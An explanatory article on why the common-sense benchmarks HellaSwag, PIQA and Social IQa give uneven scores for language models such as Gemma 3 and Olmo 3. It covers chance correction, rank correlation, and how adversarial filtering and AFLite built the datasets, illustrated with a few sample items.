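# Why HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA can disagree about a language model's common sense

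## Three tests of common sense and what it means for them to disagree

HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa (SIQA) are multiple-choice tests of everyday common sense. Researchers use them to compare language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Overlapping groups at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington published the tests in 2019 and 2020, and Yejin Choi was an author of all three. Developers of open models still report the scores. Each test covers a part of what people ordinarily call common sense, but a model's published scores vary much more across the three than one might expect.

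Gemma 3, a family of downloadable models that Google DeepMind released in March 2025, is a convenient example because it comes in four sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and "1B" means one billion parameters. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) gives all three scores for each size. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026), which covers the next generation, includes none of the three in its main table of results. The Allen Institute still uses the tests. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of their own model and, for comparison, the largest Gemma 3.

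| Model | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | SIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3 | 73.8 | 48.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 81.8 | 53.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.6 | 83.3 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, tested by Ettinger and colleagues | 86.0 | 90.3 | 81.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.7 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.8 | 85.6 | 83.9 |

In Google's own figures, HellaSwag scores rise by 23.3 points from the smallest model to the largest, PIQA scores by 9.5 and SIQA scores by only 6.0. Olmo 3 shows the same order over a narrower range of sizes, with gains of 7.1, 5.4 and 3.6 points. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports the same pattern for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on HellaSwag and PIQA, the only two of the tests for which figures exist. From the 0.8B model to the 9B model, HellaSwag scores rise from 54.9% to 80.4% and PIQA scores from 71.9% to 80.6%. The smallest Qwen model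 therefore looks far better at PIQA than at HellaSwag, while the 9B model looks about equally good at both.

Google recorded 54.9% for Gemma 3 27B on SIQA, but Ettinger and colleagues recorded 81.2% when they put the questions to the model in a different format (fifth row of the table). Using their score instead of Google's removes most of the 31-point gap between HellaSwag and SIQA. This counts against reading Google's figures as evidence that language models learn the course of everyday events quickly but learn hardly anything about people.

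The tests can agree about which models are better even when a model's scores on them are uneven. The four Gemma 3 models are in the same order in every column, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) found that the three tests rank a varied set of 23 models very similarly. Weak correlation between the tests is the exception, and they tend to disagree when the models are similar in strength.

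### What the tests ask

Common sense has no agreed boundary. Gevers and Daelemans treat it as broad everyday background knowledge about objects and events, other people's beliefs, goals and feelings, and what usually follows from what. On this view it is not a single skill, and a test can only cover part of it.

HellaSwag draws on knowledge of how events unfold. The model reads the beginning of a scene and chooses the most plausible continuation from four. In an example from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, a woman is outdoors with a bucket, trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away from her. She might next

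- rinse out the bucket and dry the dog's head,
- use a hose to stop the dog from getting soapy,
- get the dog wet, after which it runs off again, or
- climb into a bathtub with the dog.

The third ending is correct. The others mention things related to washing a dog (hoses, soap, a tub) but make little sense for a dog that is still dry and does not want a bath.

PIQA tests common sense about the properties of physical objects, what people can do with them and how to handle them. Each question states a practical goal and offers two solutions, often worded almost identically. In one example from *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020), the goal is to make an outdoor pillow. Both solutions involve blowing into an object and tying it off with a rubber band, but the object is a tin can in one and a trash bag in the other.

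*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) presents SIQA, a set of questions about motives, emotional reactions and what people are likely to do before or after an event. In one of them, Tracy accidentally pressed up against Austin in a small elevator, and it was awkward. The question is why Tracy did this, and the options are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator and to get flirty with Austin. Most people see at once that the answer is to squeeze into the elevator, because it was cramped.

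An *item* is one such question with its context and answer options. The *key* is the option that the benchmark counts as correct, and the other options are *distractors*. The key records the test makers' judgement, which other people may not share.

Distractors are hard to write well. If crowd workers often wrote wrong answers by negating the right one, for example, a model could score well by avoiding options that contain "not", without understanding the situation. Such a giveaway pattern is called an *annotation artifact*. Zellers and colleagues cite earlier research that found subtle but strong artifacts in tests where people wrote the wrong endings. HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA each use a different method to try to keep artifacts out.

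Testers also differ in how they prepare the model. Around 2019, researchers usually used *fine-tuning*, in which they trained the model further on the benchmark's practice items and their answers, then tested it on items it had not seen. PIQA has about 16,000 practice items and SIQA has 33,410. In *zero-shot* evaluation, the model gets neither this training nor any solved examples. Google tested Gemma 3 zero-shot on PIQA and SIQA but gave it ten solved examples before each HellaSwag question, so the model's scores on the three benchmarks come from two different procedures.

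Fine-tuning can affect a benchmark score more than model size does. BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model that Google released in 2018, scored 64.5% on SIQA after fine-tuning. That is almost ten points above the score Google reports for Gemma 3 27B, which is about eighty times larger. On HellaSwag, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and Gemma 85.6%. BERT's higher SIQA score probably doesn't mean it understood people better than Gemma does, because a score also depends on how the model was trained and tested.

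A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Ettinger and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that two benchmarks measure similar things if they rank models similarly. The rule is useful for sorting dozens of benchmarks into groups, but it is loose. Larger and better-trained models tend to improve at nearly everything, so two tests of quite different abilities can put a mixed set of models in the same order. Gevers and Daelemans therefore look for *criterion validity* instead, by checking whether a model's score on a common-sense test predicts its performance on other tasks that need the same ability. They also check whether model size and results on unrelated tests would have predicted that performance equally well.

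### Correcting for guessing

The number of options alone makes the raw percentages hard to compare. A model that picks at random gets 25% on HellaSwag, 33.3% on SIQA and 50% on PIQA. A standard correction starts from a simple picture of the test-taker. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If *g* is the guessing rate, its accuracy *p* will be

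*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

and solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Random guessing now scores 0 on every test and a perfect score is 100%. BERT-Large is a useful example because all three tests' papers report its score after fine-tuning. Its HellaSwag score of 47.3% becomes (47.3 − 25) / 75, or 29.7%. Its PIQA score of 66.8% becomes (66.8 − 50) / 50, or 33.6%, and its SIQA score of 64.5% becomes (64.5 − 33.3) / 66.7, or 46.8%. The same correction applies to the human scores in the three papers.

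| Test | Options | BERT-Large, raw (%) | BERT-Large, corrected (%) | Humans, raw (%) | Humans, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 47.3 | 29.7 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| PIQA | 2 | 66.8 | 33.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| SIQA | 3 | 64.5 | 46.8 | 84.4 | 76.6 |

BERT's raw score was highest on PIQA, with SIQA about two points behind. After correction for guessing, SIQA leads by 13 points, and PIQA is within four points of HellaSwag, much closer than before. When Sap and colleagues gave a random 900 of their test items to new workers, the workers chose the answer marked correct 84.4% of the time, so the realistic ceiling is lower on SIQA than on the other two tests. Comparing BERT with people therefore widens SIQA's lead, as BERT's corrected score was about 61% of the corrected human score on SIQA, 37% on PIQA and 32% on HellaSwag.

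Correcting for guessing also changes the Gemma 3 figures. The 1B model's raw score is 11.5 points higher on PIQA than on HellaSwag, but its corrected scores are 47.6% on PIQA and 49.7% on HellaSwag. Its apparent strength in physical knowledge came from PIQA having two answer options instead of four. From 1B to 27B, the corrected scores rise by about 31 points on HellaSwag, 19 on PIQA and 9 on SIQA. HellaSwag still gains most and SIQA least, so guessing does not explain the uneven growth with size.

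Correcting for chance rescales all scores on a test in the same way, so it cannot change which of two models is ahead on that test. It also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge picks each option equally often, which is doubtful for these benchmarks. An artifact lifts such a model above the guessing rate, while a distractor that was kept because it fooled an earlier model can pull it below. BERT is an awkward reference point because HellaSwag and PIQA used BERT-Large itself to filter out easy material, and its low scores there partly reflect that choice.

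### Three kinds of disagreement

People who say that HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA disagree may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The simplest kind of disagreement is when a model scores high on one test and low on another. Gemma 3 27B, for example, scores 85.6% on HellaSwag and 54.9% on SIQA. But percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, because they also depend on the number of options, the quality of the wrong options, the share of questions with doubtful answer keys and the question format. Correcting for chance accounts only for the number of options. A gap in scores therefore does not establish that a model knows more about everyday physical activities than about social situations.

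A difference in ranking involves at least two models: one is ahead on HellaSwag and behind on SIQA. Here the height of the scores drops out, since only the order counts. The usual measure is *rank correlation*, which runs from −1, when one test exactly reverses the order of the other, to 1, when the orders are identical. In Spearman's version, one ranks *n* models on each test, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and computes

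ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* has scores for seven models, four from Gemma 3 and three from the previous generation, Gemma 2. HellaSwag and SIQA rank five of the seven identically and swap the top two. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/336, or 0.96. HellaSwag and PIQA also give 0.96, and PIQA and SIQA give 0.93. These correlations are very high, even though scores on the tests differ by as much as thirty points. But they somewhat overstate how well the tests agree, because a 27B model will outscore a 1B model from the same family on any reasonable test.

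The top two models swap places depending on the test. Gemma 2 27B beats Gemma 3 27B on HellaSwag (86.4% to 85.6%) and narrowly on PIQA (83.5% to 83.3%), but loses on SIQA (53.8% to 54.9%). These margins are small. SIQA's development set has 1,954 items, so a score near 54% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, as large as the gap between the models. Vollmer's tests give stronger evidence of disagreement. They put the small model Trinity Nano 3.5 points behind Qwen3 8B on HellaSwag but 2.0 points ahead of it on PIQA. The HellaSwag gap, on about 10,000 items, is well beyond sampling error. The PIQA gap is less certain because that test has only about a fifth as many items.

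Developers see the remaining kind of disagreement when they change a model's training and one score moves while another barely does. Between OLMo 2 7B and its successor Olmo 3 7B, the HellaSwag score fell by 4.5 points, PIQA hardly changed (80.1% to 80.2%) and SIQA rose by 2.8 points. Judged by HellaSwag alone, the new model would have looked worse. Ettinger and colleagues changed much of the recipe at once, including the training text, so the comparison can't show which change caused the differences. They also ran HellaSwag in a different format from the other two tests, and a model can get better at handling a format without learning anything new about the world.

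*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports a narrower experiment. Its training method has a model produce eight candidate continuations of a text and then compares them for quality. One version compared each candidate with a single reference continuation, and the other compared all the candidates with one another. Switching from the first version to the second raised SIQA from 43.8% to 45.9% and HellaSwag from 49.8% to 51.4%, while PIQA barely changed, from 75.8% to 75.6%. Noise could account for some of these small differences. Still, the pattern was similar when the comparisons judged factual accuracy instead of quality, with gains of 1.7 points on SIQA, 1.1 on HellaSwag and 0.4 on PIQA. The PIQA scores alone would have given almost no reason to prefer either version.

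## HellaSwag: wrong endings written by one machine and selected to fool another

HellaSwag scores rise faster with model size than PIQA or SIQA scores do, and the source of its wrong answers may be part of the reason. One language model wrote them, and the test's makers used a second model to pick the ones that were hardest to tell from human writing. Much the same team had tried this method a year earlier on a test called SWAG, but a new model nearly solved it within months, so they built HellaSwag to fix the problem.

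### SWAG and what gave its answers away

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) turned descriptions of videos and films into 113,000 questions. Each question gives the model one caption and the opening noun phrase of the next, and the model chooses among four ways to finish the second caption. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. In the right ending she nervously puts her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

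In the evaluation items, the right ending is always the caption that actually came next. The wrong endings came from an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. Zellers and colleagues trained it on books and then on captions, and used it to generate 1,023 endings for each question. They then used four simple classifiers to discard the endings that were easy to recognise as machine-written. The classifiers used only features of style, such as an ending's length, how predictable its words were and which common words it contained. During the filtering, the classifiers' combined accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Crowd workers made a final check, after which the best model in the SWAG paper scored 59.2%. Five workers voting together scored 88% on a sample of 100 questions.

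Google released BERT about two months after SWAG appeared. *BERT* (2018) reports that BERT-Large scored 86.3% on SWAG, slightly above the 85% that SWAG's first author had scored on the sample. Metz (2018) covered the result for the *New York Times* in *Finally, a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence*. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute, cautioned in the article that machines were still a long way from human common sense.

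In 2019, Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG, including one without the context, to find out what it had learned. Such an *answer-only test* shows how much of its score a model keeps when it sees only the options.

| What BERT-Large was given | Accuracy on SWAG (%) |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7 |
| Endings only | 74.8 |
| Endings only, each with its words in random order | 60.4 |

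BERT scored 61.7 points above the guessing rate with the full question and 49.8 points above it with the endings alone, about four-fifths as much. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same comparison and got 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it, so the endings alone again gave about four-fifths of the margin over guessing.

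These scores partly reflect knowledge of the world, because a model can reject some endings without seeing the context. The SWAG paper gives the example of riding a horse using a hose. The scrambled endings are stronger evidence of artifacts. Scrambling destroys most of a sentence's meaning, yet BERT still scored slightly higher on scrambled endings than any model in the SWAG paper had scored on complete questions. The LSTM's choice of words must therefore have differed a good deal from people's. Trichelair and colleagues also read through the wrong endings and found repeated words and other signs of machine writing. They did not conclude that BERT ignored the context altogether, since including it raised the score by 10.9 points.

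The SWAG paper had already warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, because its filters checked only the style of the second sentence. One model in that paper scored about 43% when given only the endings.

### Adversarial filtering step by step

Both tests rely on *adversarial filtering* (AF), which aims for a set of questions where training on one part is little help with the rest. Zellers and colleagues put this aim in mathematical form in 2018. For a dataset *D* of *N* items and a type of model *f*, they define

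*I*(*D*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*₋ᵢ, item *i*)

Here *f*₋ᵢ is the model after training on every item except *i*, and *L* measures how badly it then does on item *i*. If the wrong endings share a telltale style, the model picks it up from the other items and *I* is small. AF looks for wrong endings that make *I* large. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so it improves the selection a little at a time:

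1. A *generator* writes many candidate endings for each context. A few of them become the item's current wrong endings (nine for HellaSwag's video items and five for its how-to items).
2. The program splits the items at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. A *discriminator* trains on the 80%. It gives every ending a score and learns to score the human ending highest.
4. The discriminator then scores the other 20%. A wrong ending is easy if it scores below the true one. The program swaps easy endings for unused candidates that score higher than the ones they replace. In SWAG it swapped two per item in each round.
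5. The program makes a new random split, trains a fresh discriminator and repeats the process until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.
6. People read the results and throw out machine-written endings that look real.

AF makes a new split in each round, so every item is in the test part at some point, and the finished dataset should be hard however someone later divides it. With a single fixed split, AF would only make one test set hard for a model trained on one training set.

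The item about the woman and the dog illustrates this. Its final three wrong endings are the real ones from HellaSwag. The earlier endings and all the scores are made up, and the item has three wrong endings at a time instead of nine.

| She... | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| gets the dog wet, after which it runs off again (true) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| climbs into a bathtub with the dog | 2.1 | 1.4 |
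| dog the dog bucket | −2.6, out | |
| plays the drums on a stage | −0.9, out | |
| uses a hose to stop the dog from getting soapy | 1.9, in | 1.6 |
| washes the soap with the dog | 0.3, in | −0.5, out |
| rinses out the bucket and dries the dog's head | | 1.3, in |

In the first round, the discriminator easily spots the garbled ending and the one about drums. The program replaces them with two candidates that score higher. One of these, about washing the soap, still scores below the true ending, but AF only requires a replacement to score higher than the ending it replaces. The item then stays unchanged for some rounds in the training part. When it returns to the test part, a new discriminator gives all the endings different scores. The soap ending is now the only easy one, and its replacement scores 1.3. Every wrong ending now scores above the true one, so the discriminator gets the item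 wrong.

Suppose AF had also produced "fills the bucket with water". A discriminator would probably score this ending highly, because filling the bucket is a sensible thing to do before bathing a dog. AF cannot distinguish a convincing wrong ending from a second right one and tends to keep both, so people have to do the last step.

### Why the generator mattered

AF can only choose from what the generator has written, so it can't remove a flaw that every candidate shares. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues tested whether this had been SWAG's problem. They ran AF twice on video captions, both times with BERT-Large as the discriminator. The candidates came from SWAG's LSTM in one run and from OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, in the other.

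BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% with the LSTM's endings but dropped below 30%, close to guessing, with GPT's. Only the generator differed between the runs, so a stronger filter alone could not have made SWAG hard for BERT, which could usually detect even the most convincing of the LSTM's endings.

For HellaSwag the team therefore used the strongest models available to them for each job, GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the discriminator. They built versions with other filters and found that the discriminator's strength matters too. Before generating the endings, they trained GPT further on text from the test's two sources. They had it pick each word at random according to its probabilities, because searching for the most probable sentence would have filled the wrong endings with common words, which would have been another artifact.

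### Video captions and how-to articles

About a third of HellaSwag comes from ActivityNet Captions, a collection of online video descriptions that SWAG also used. *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017) reports that each crowd worker watched a video and described it in a coherent paragraph of at least three sentences, and that the sentences averaged 13.5 words. The videos carry labels such as "shaving" or "sharpening knives". HellaSwag left out the film descriptions that made up the rest of SWAG.

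Zellers and colleagues replaced them with 80,000 passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles on subjects from folding an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. The model is given up to three sentences of an article and has to pick the text that follows. In one example, on right of way, the passage explains how to stop at stop signs and red lights. The true continuation tells drivers to stop before the white line, if there is one, and wait for traffic to clear. One of GPT's endings uses the right vocabulary but gives the dangerous advice to stop for no more than two seconds or until the light turns yellow.

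The correct ending of a video item describes what somebody does next, while the correct ending of a WikiHow item gives the next piece of advice. Although the best-known HellaSwag example, about a dog, is a video item, WikiHow supplies 68% of the 10,042 validation items that developers generally use. A HellaSwag score therefore mostly measures how well a model continues how-to articles.

The team tried WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. At first, BERT picked out the human ending 70% to 90% of the time. AF brought this down to about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two and 50% for three. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT could detect.

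People also find the true ending more easily when the endings are longer. Before any human filtering, they found it 93.5% of the time on WikiHow, where GPT's two-sentence endings averaged 41 tokens (words or pieces of words). On ActivityNet, where the endings averaged 13 tokens, they found it only 60% of the time. Many of the short machine endings were reasonable. Zellers and colleagues call two-sentence endings, after about three sentences of context, a "Goldilocks zone" because the text is long enough for GPT to write nonsense that people notice, but short enough for BERT to miss much of it.

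The evidence for this zone is stronger for BERT than for people. The experiment with one to three sentences isolates the effect of length on BERT. The comparison for people uses two sources that differ in subject and style as well as length, and the team only hypothesize that length explains the difference. The zone also depends on the two models, because a better generator would produce longer text before making a mistake, and a better discriminator would detect mistakes in shorter text.

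### What the human check changed

Human workers then reviewed the items in several rounds. For each context, they saw six endings, the true one and five that had survived AF, and rated how likely each was. The team kept the three machine endings rated least likely and replaced the other two with new ones for the next round. The team weighted each worker's answers by that worker's record so far and disqualified workers who tended to prefer the machine's endings. Workers still gave the true ending a low rating in some contexts, so the team kept only the items where workers agreed most clearly on the true ending, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow.

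| | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of machine endings (tokens) | 13 | 41 |
| People, before the human check (%) | 60 | 93.5 |
| BERT-Large, before the human check (%) | 25.5 | 41.1 |
| People, final test set (%) | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| BERT-Large, final test set (%) | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| Items kept | 25,000 | 45,000 |

The check changed the ActivityNet part most. People's accuracy rose by 34 points, but BERT's doubled. Many of the endings that had fooled BERT had also fooled people, so removing them partly reversed AF's effect. BERT also trained for longer on the finished dataset than it had during filtering, which probably explains some of its gain. For BERT, the ActivityNet items were initially harder than the WikiHow items but ended up easier.

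Human scores are high partly because the test's makers removed items that people found confusing. This is a reasonable way to build a test with clear answers, but it means the 95.6% human score doesn't estimate how often people can guess what comes next in a video or an article.

The paper's total is 70,000 items, but the copy distributed with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, has 59,950. That copy has 21,504 items from ActivityNet and 38,446 from WikiHow, almost the same proportions as in the paper.

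### The first results and how long they lasted

After fine-tuning on about 40,000 practice items, BERT-Large scored 47.3%, less than half the human score. It was still the best of the models tested in May 2019, even though AF had selected the wrong endings to fool it. The model that had scored 59.2% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

Half of the test items come from categories of activity or article that are absent from the training items. BERT-Large scored 49.7% on familiar categories and 45.0% on new ones. People, who had no training items to learn from, did equally well on both.

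The leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept until November 2024 breaks the scores down by source.

| | Overall (%) | ActivityNet (%) | WikiHow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| BERT-Base (May 2019) | 40.5 | 45.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT (May 2019) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| BERT-Large (May 2019) | 47.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| RoBERTa (July 2019) | 85.2 | 74.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 95.3 | 90.1 | 98.0 |

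BERT-Base, a smaller BERT about the size of GPT, beats GPT on the video captions and loses to it on the how-to articles. The same reversal appears in the validation set. So two models can swap places between two sets of HellaSwag questions, even though the same people made both sets with the same method. Models this close in strength probably also swap places sometimes between HellaSwag and a test built very differently.

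HellaSwag did not stay hard for long. The 2019 paper fitted a trend line to existing models' scores and estimated that reaching human-level performance would take over 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor, unless methods improved. Two months later RoBERTa, essentially BERT trained longer on more text, scored 85.2%.

BERT-Large had done worse on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, but RoBERTa scored 16 points higher on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, and GPT-4 later scored higher than people on WikiHow. This fits the result of the length experiment, since longer machine-written endings contain more mistakes for a stronger model to catch. Another possible reason is that later models had seen more writing like WikiHow's during training.

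### Little carried over from SWAG

BERT does not seem to have learned a general ability to judge what happens next from SWAG, because it did poorly on HellaSwag, which has the same format and shares one of SWAG's sources. Zellers and colleagues trained BERT-Large on SWAG and found that it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, 12 points below the same model trained on HellaSwag. On the WikiHow items alone it scored 28%, barely better than guessing.

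Transfer in the other direction, from HellaSwag to SWAG, worked better. A BERT trained on HellaSwag scored about 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG itself, but it still scored 69% on the film descriptions, a source it had never trained on. A likely explanation is that SWAG's LSTM-written endings were poor enough for a model to detect even when it had been trained on a different generator's text.

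The 34.6% is not entirely fair to SWAG, because AF had chosen HellaSwag's wrong endings to fool BERT. *CODAH* (2019) gives similar evidence without machine-written endings. Its questions are in SWAG's format, but people wrote them to fool models. After training on all 73,000 of SWAG's practice items, BERT scored 84.2% on SWAG but only 41.3% on CODAH. When it trained on about 2,200 of CODAH's own questions instead, it scored 67.5% on CODAH. BERT could therefore handle the format, but it had learned less that was useful for CODAH from SWAG's practice items than from a much smaller number of questions written by people.

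### What a high score rewards

In HellaSwag, the correct ending is the text that a person actually wrote next, and the wrong endings are continuations generated by a 2018 language model. Knowledge of the world is one way to tell them apart, as in the item about the dog. In another item, an article's advice is to blame technology for unfinished homework. BERT-Large chose an ending about flying at high speed on a plane and a laptop that fails to charge, apparently because it contained many words related to technology. The correct ending is that most people, including teachers, have had technical problems. To choose it, a model has to follow the purpose of the advice.

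A model can also find the right ending by recognising clumsy writing in the wrong ones. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that choosing the least faulty text is often enough. This matters especially in zero-shot scoring, which usually counts the ending the model finds most probable as its answer. Language models are trained to predict human writing, so a better model should generally give higher probabilities to the human ending and lower ones to GPT's mistakes, whether or not it has learned anything more about dogs or homework. This makes HellaSwag closer to the models' training task than a test with human-written wrong answers, which may help explain why HellaSwag scores rise so steeply with model size.

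Zellers and colleagues anticipated that future models might answer correctly only by picking up on spurious patterns. They proposed building a new version with the latest generator and discriminator whenever models solved the old one. Developers have instead kept using the 2019 version, for which the first GPT wrote the wrong endings.

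## PIQA: household tasks with a subtly wrong solution

The same worker wrote both the right and wrong solutions to each PIQA goal, usually changing only a word or two between them, so the wrong one has few of the stylistic clues that clumsy machine writing can leave in HellaSwag's wrong endings. PIQA also covers a narrower subject than HellaSwag, the properties and uses of everyday objects, which Bisk and colleagues expected to be especially hard to learn from text.

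### Knowledge that people seldom write down

They expected this because of *reporting bias*, the tendency to write about what is unusual and leave out what everybody knows. Few writers mention that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that a model trained on text has trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, because texts take common facts for granted and discuss unusual events at length. Impossible events are easier for the model to recognize, since they hardly appear in text and it gives them low probabilities. Many of PIQA's wrong solutions are closer to the unlikely events than the impossible ones, because they describe possible actions that would not work.

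Reporting bias has turned out to be a weaker obstacle than it seemed in 2019. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colour of objects. Earlier studies had found that smaller models such as RoBERTa exaggerated the bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large models could overcome some forms of it. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) notes that earlier models did poorly on physical knowledge, but that models can learn from text alone much of what people know through their senses.

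### How workers wrote the items

Bisk and colleagues first asked crowd workers to name tasks and tools without any prompt. Reporting bias affected the workers too. They kept naming forks, knives, hammers and drills, and rarely thought of shower curtains or sidewalk chalk. The team therefore gave them pages from Instructables, a website where people explain how to make, cook or repair things, and collected the items as follows:

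1. A worker glanced at a page from one of six categories: costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop. One page showed how to make three products from a sock.
2. The worker wrote two goals that the page brought to mind, without summarising it. Asking for two made it likelier that one would come from a later step, where the worker had to spell out what was already in place.
3. For each goal, the worker wrote a solution that works.
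4. The worker then wrote a "trick", a similar solution that fails. The instructions ruled out obvious tricks, such as cooking with motor oil.
5. Other workers checked the items, with a button that highlighted where the two solutions differed. The team removed items on which they disagreed, which often meant correct items that needed expert knowledge, such as special woodworking terms.
6. An algorithm called AFLite removed items that a model could predict too easily.

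Using Instructables made the objects more varied, but it is slightly at odds with the argument from reporting bias, because somebody had already written up the unusual project that inspired each item, and people do write about unusual projects. The web is less likely to contain the trick and the reason it fails.

### One or two words apart

Goals average 7.8 words. Right and wrong solutions both average 21.3 words and have almost the same distribution of lengths. Their vocabularies overlap by at least 85% for each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In about 60% of items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. A model therefore can't do well just by choosing the shorter solution or the one with more words about the topic.

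In one item, the goal is to separate egg whites from the yolk with a water bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it. The wrong solution is to place the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Both solutions end with the claim that this creates suction and lifts the yolk, so that phrase doesn't distinguish them. Squeezing drives air out of the bottle. When the person lets go, the bottle springs back, the pressure inside drops and the air outside pushes the yolk in. If the person keeps pushing, the bottle can't spring back, so no suction forms.

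The outdoor pillow item depends on a material rather than a process, because a trash bag, unlike a tin can, is flexible enough to inflate and tie off. Other items depend on a preposition, such as whether the filling goes "into" or "onto" a hard taco shell.

Some PIQA items can't be answered from physics alone. For the goal of keeping all the clocks in a house accurate, one solution is to have someone call out the time from a solar clock while another person goes from clock to clock. The other is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones. Bisk and colleagues acknowledge that both solutions may work in such cases and that the correct answer is the more convenient one. Getting these items right requires matching people's preferences as well as knowing about objects.

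### How AFLite chooses what to delete

Even subtly wrong solutions can contain artifacts, since workers often made a solution wrong by adding a negation or changing a number. AFLite (short for "lightweight adversarial filtering") looks for items in which such artifacts give away the answer. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite for a test in which the model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

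AFLite needs a numerical description of each item, called an *embedding*. To get one, Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 valid questions, set those questions aside for good, and ran the other 47,000 through the model once. The long list of numbers that RoBERTa computed for each question became its embedding. AFLite then repeats these steps:

1. It draws 10,000 items at random and trains a *linear classifier* on their embeddings. This very simple model gives each number a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to choose an option.
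2. The classifier predicts the key of every item it did not train on.
3. AFLite does this 64 times with different random draws. An item's *predictability score* is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. AFLite deletes the 500 items with the highest scores, provided that they score at least 0.75.
5. It starts again with the remaining items. It stops when fewer than 500 items reach the threshold in a round, or when too few items are left to train on.

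With these settings, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for each item in the first round. The table shows how this could work for five items in a large set. The pillow and egg items come from PIQA, but the other three items and all the scores are invented. In the invented items, the wrong solution is the right one with "do not" added.

| Goal | First round | Some rounds later |
|---|---|---|
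| Keep bread soft | 49 of 50 (0.98), deleted | |
| Dry wet boots | 46 of 50 (0.92), deleted | |
| Stop a door from squeaking | 39 of 50 (0.78), kept | 35 of 50 (0.70), kept |
| Make an outdoor pillow | 27 of 50 (0.54), kept | 26 of 50 (0.52), kept |
| Separate an egg | 23 of 50 (0.46), kept | 24 of 50 (0.48), kept |

The classifiers have learned that solutions with "do not" tend to be wrong. The bread and boots items are among the 500 most predictable, so AFLite deletes them. The door item also scores above the 0.75 threshold, but 500 other items score higher. Some rounds later, AFLite has removed so many items of this type that new classifiers learn the pattern less well. The door item's score then drops below the threshold, so it stays in the test. AFLite thus makes a pattern less useful without necessarily removing every example of it.

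Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later worked out the theory. If *p*(*i*) is the chance that a classifier trained without item *i* gets it right, a set *S* of items has an average predictability of

*R*(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *p*(*i*)

where |*S*| is the number of items. The ideal filter would find the set with the lowest *R* among all sets of at least a given size. There are far too many sets to check, so AFLite removes the most predictable items a batch at a time. Repetition matters. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered another dataset once with a single classifier, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the result, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

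### What AFLite removed from other tests

WinoGrande shrank from 47,000 questions to 12,282. In one of the deleted questions, a monkey loved playing with some balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A model can work out that "them" means the balls just by matching the positive words "exciting" and "loved". In one of the remaining questions, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Matching positive and negative words doesn't help a model decide who "he" is.

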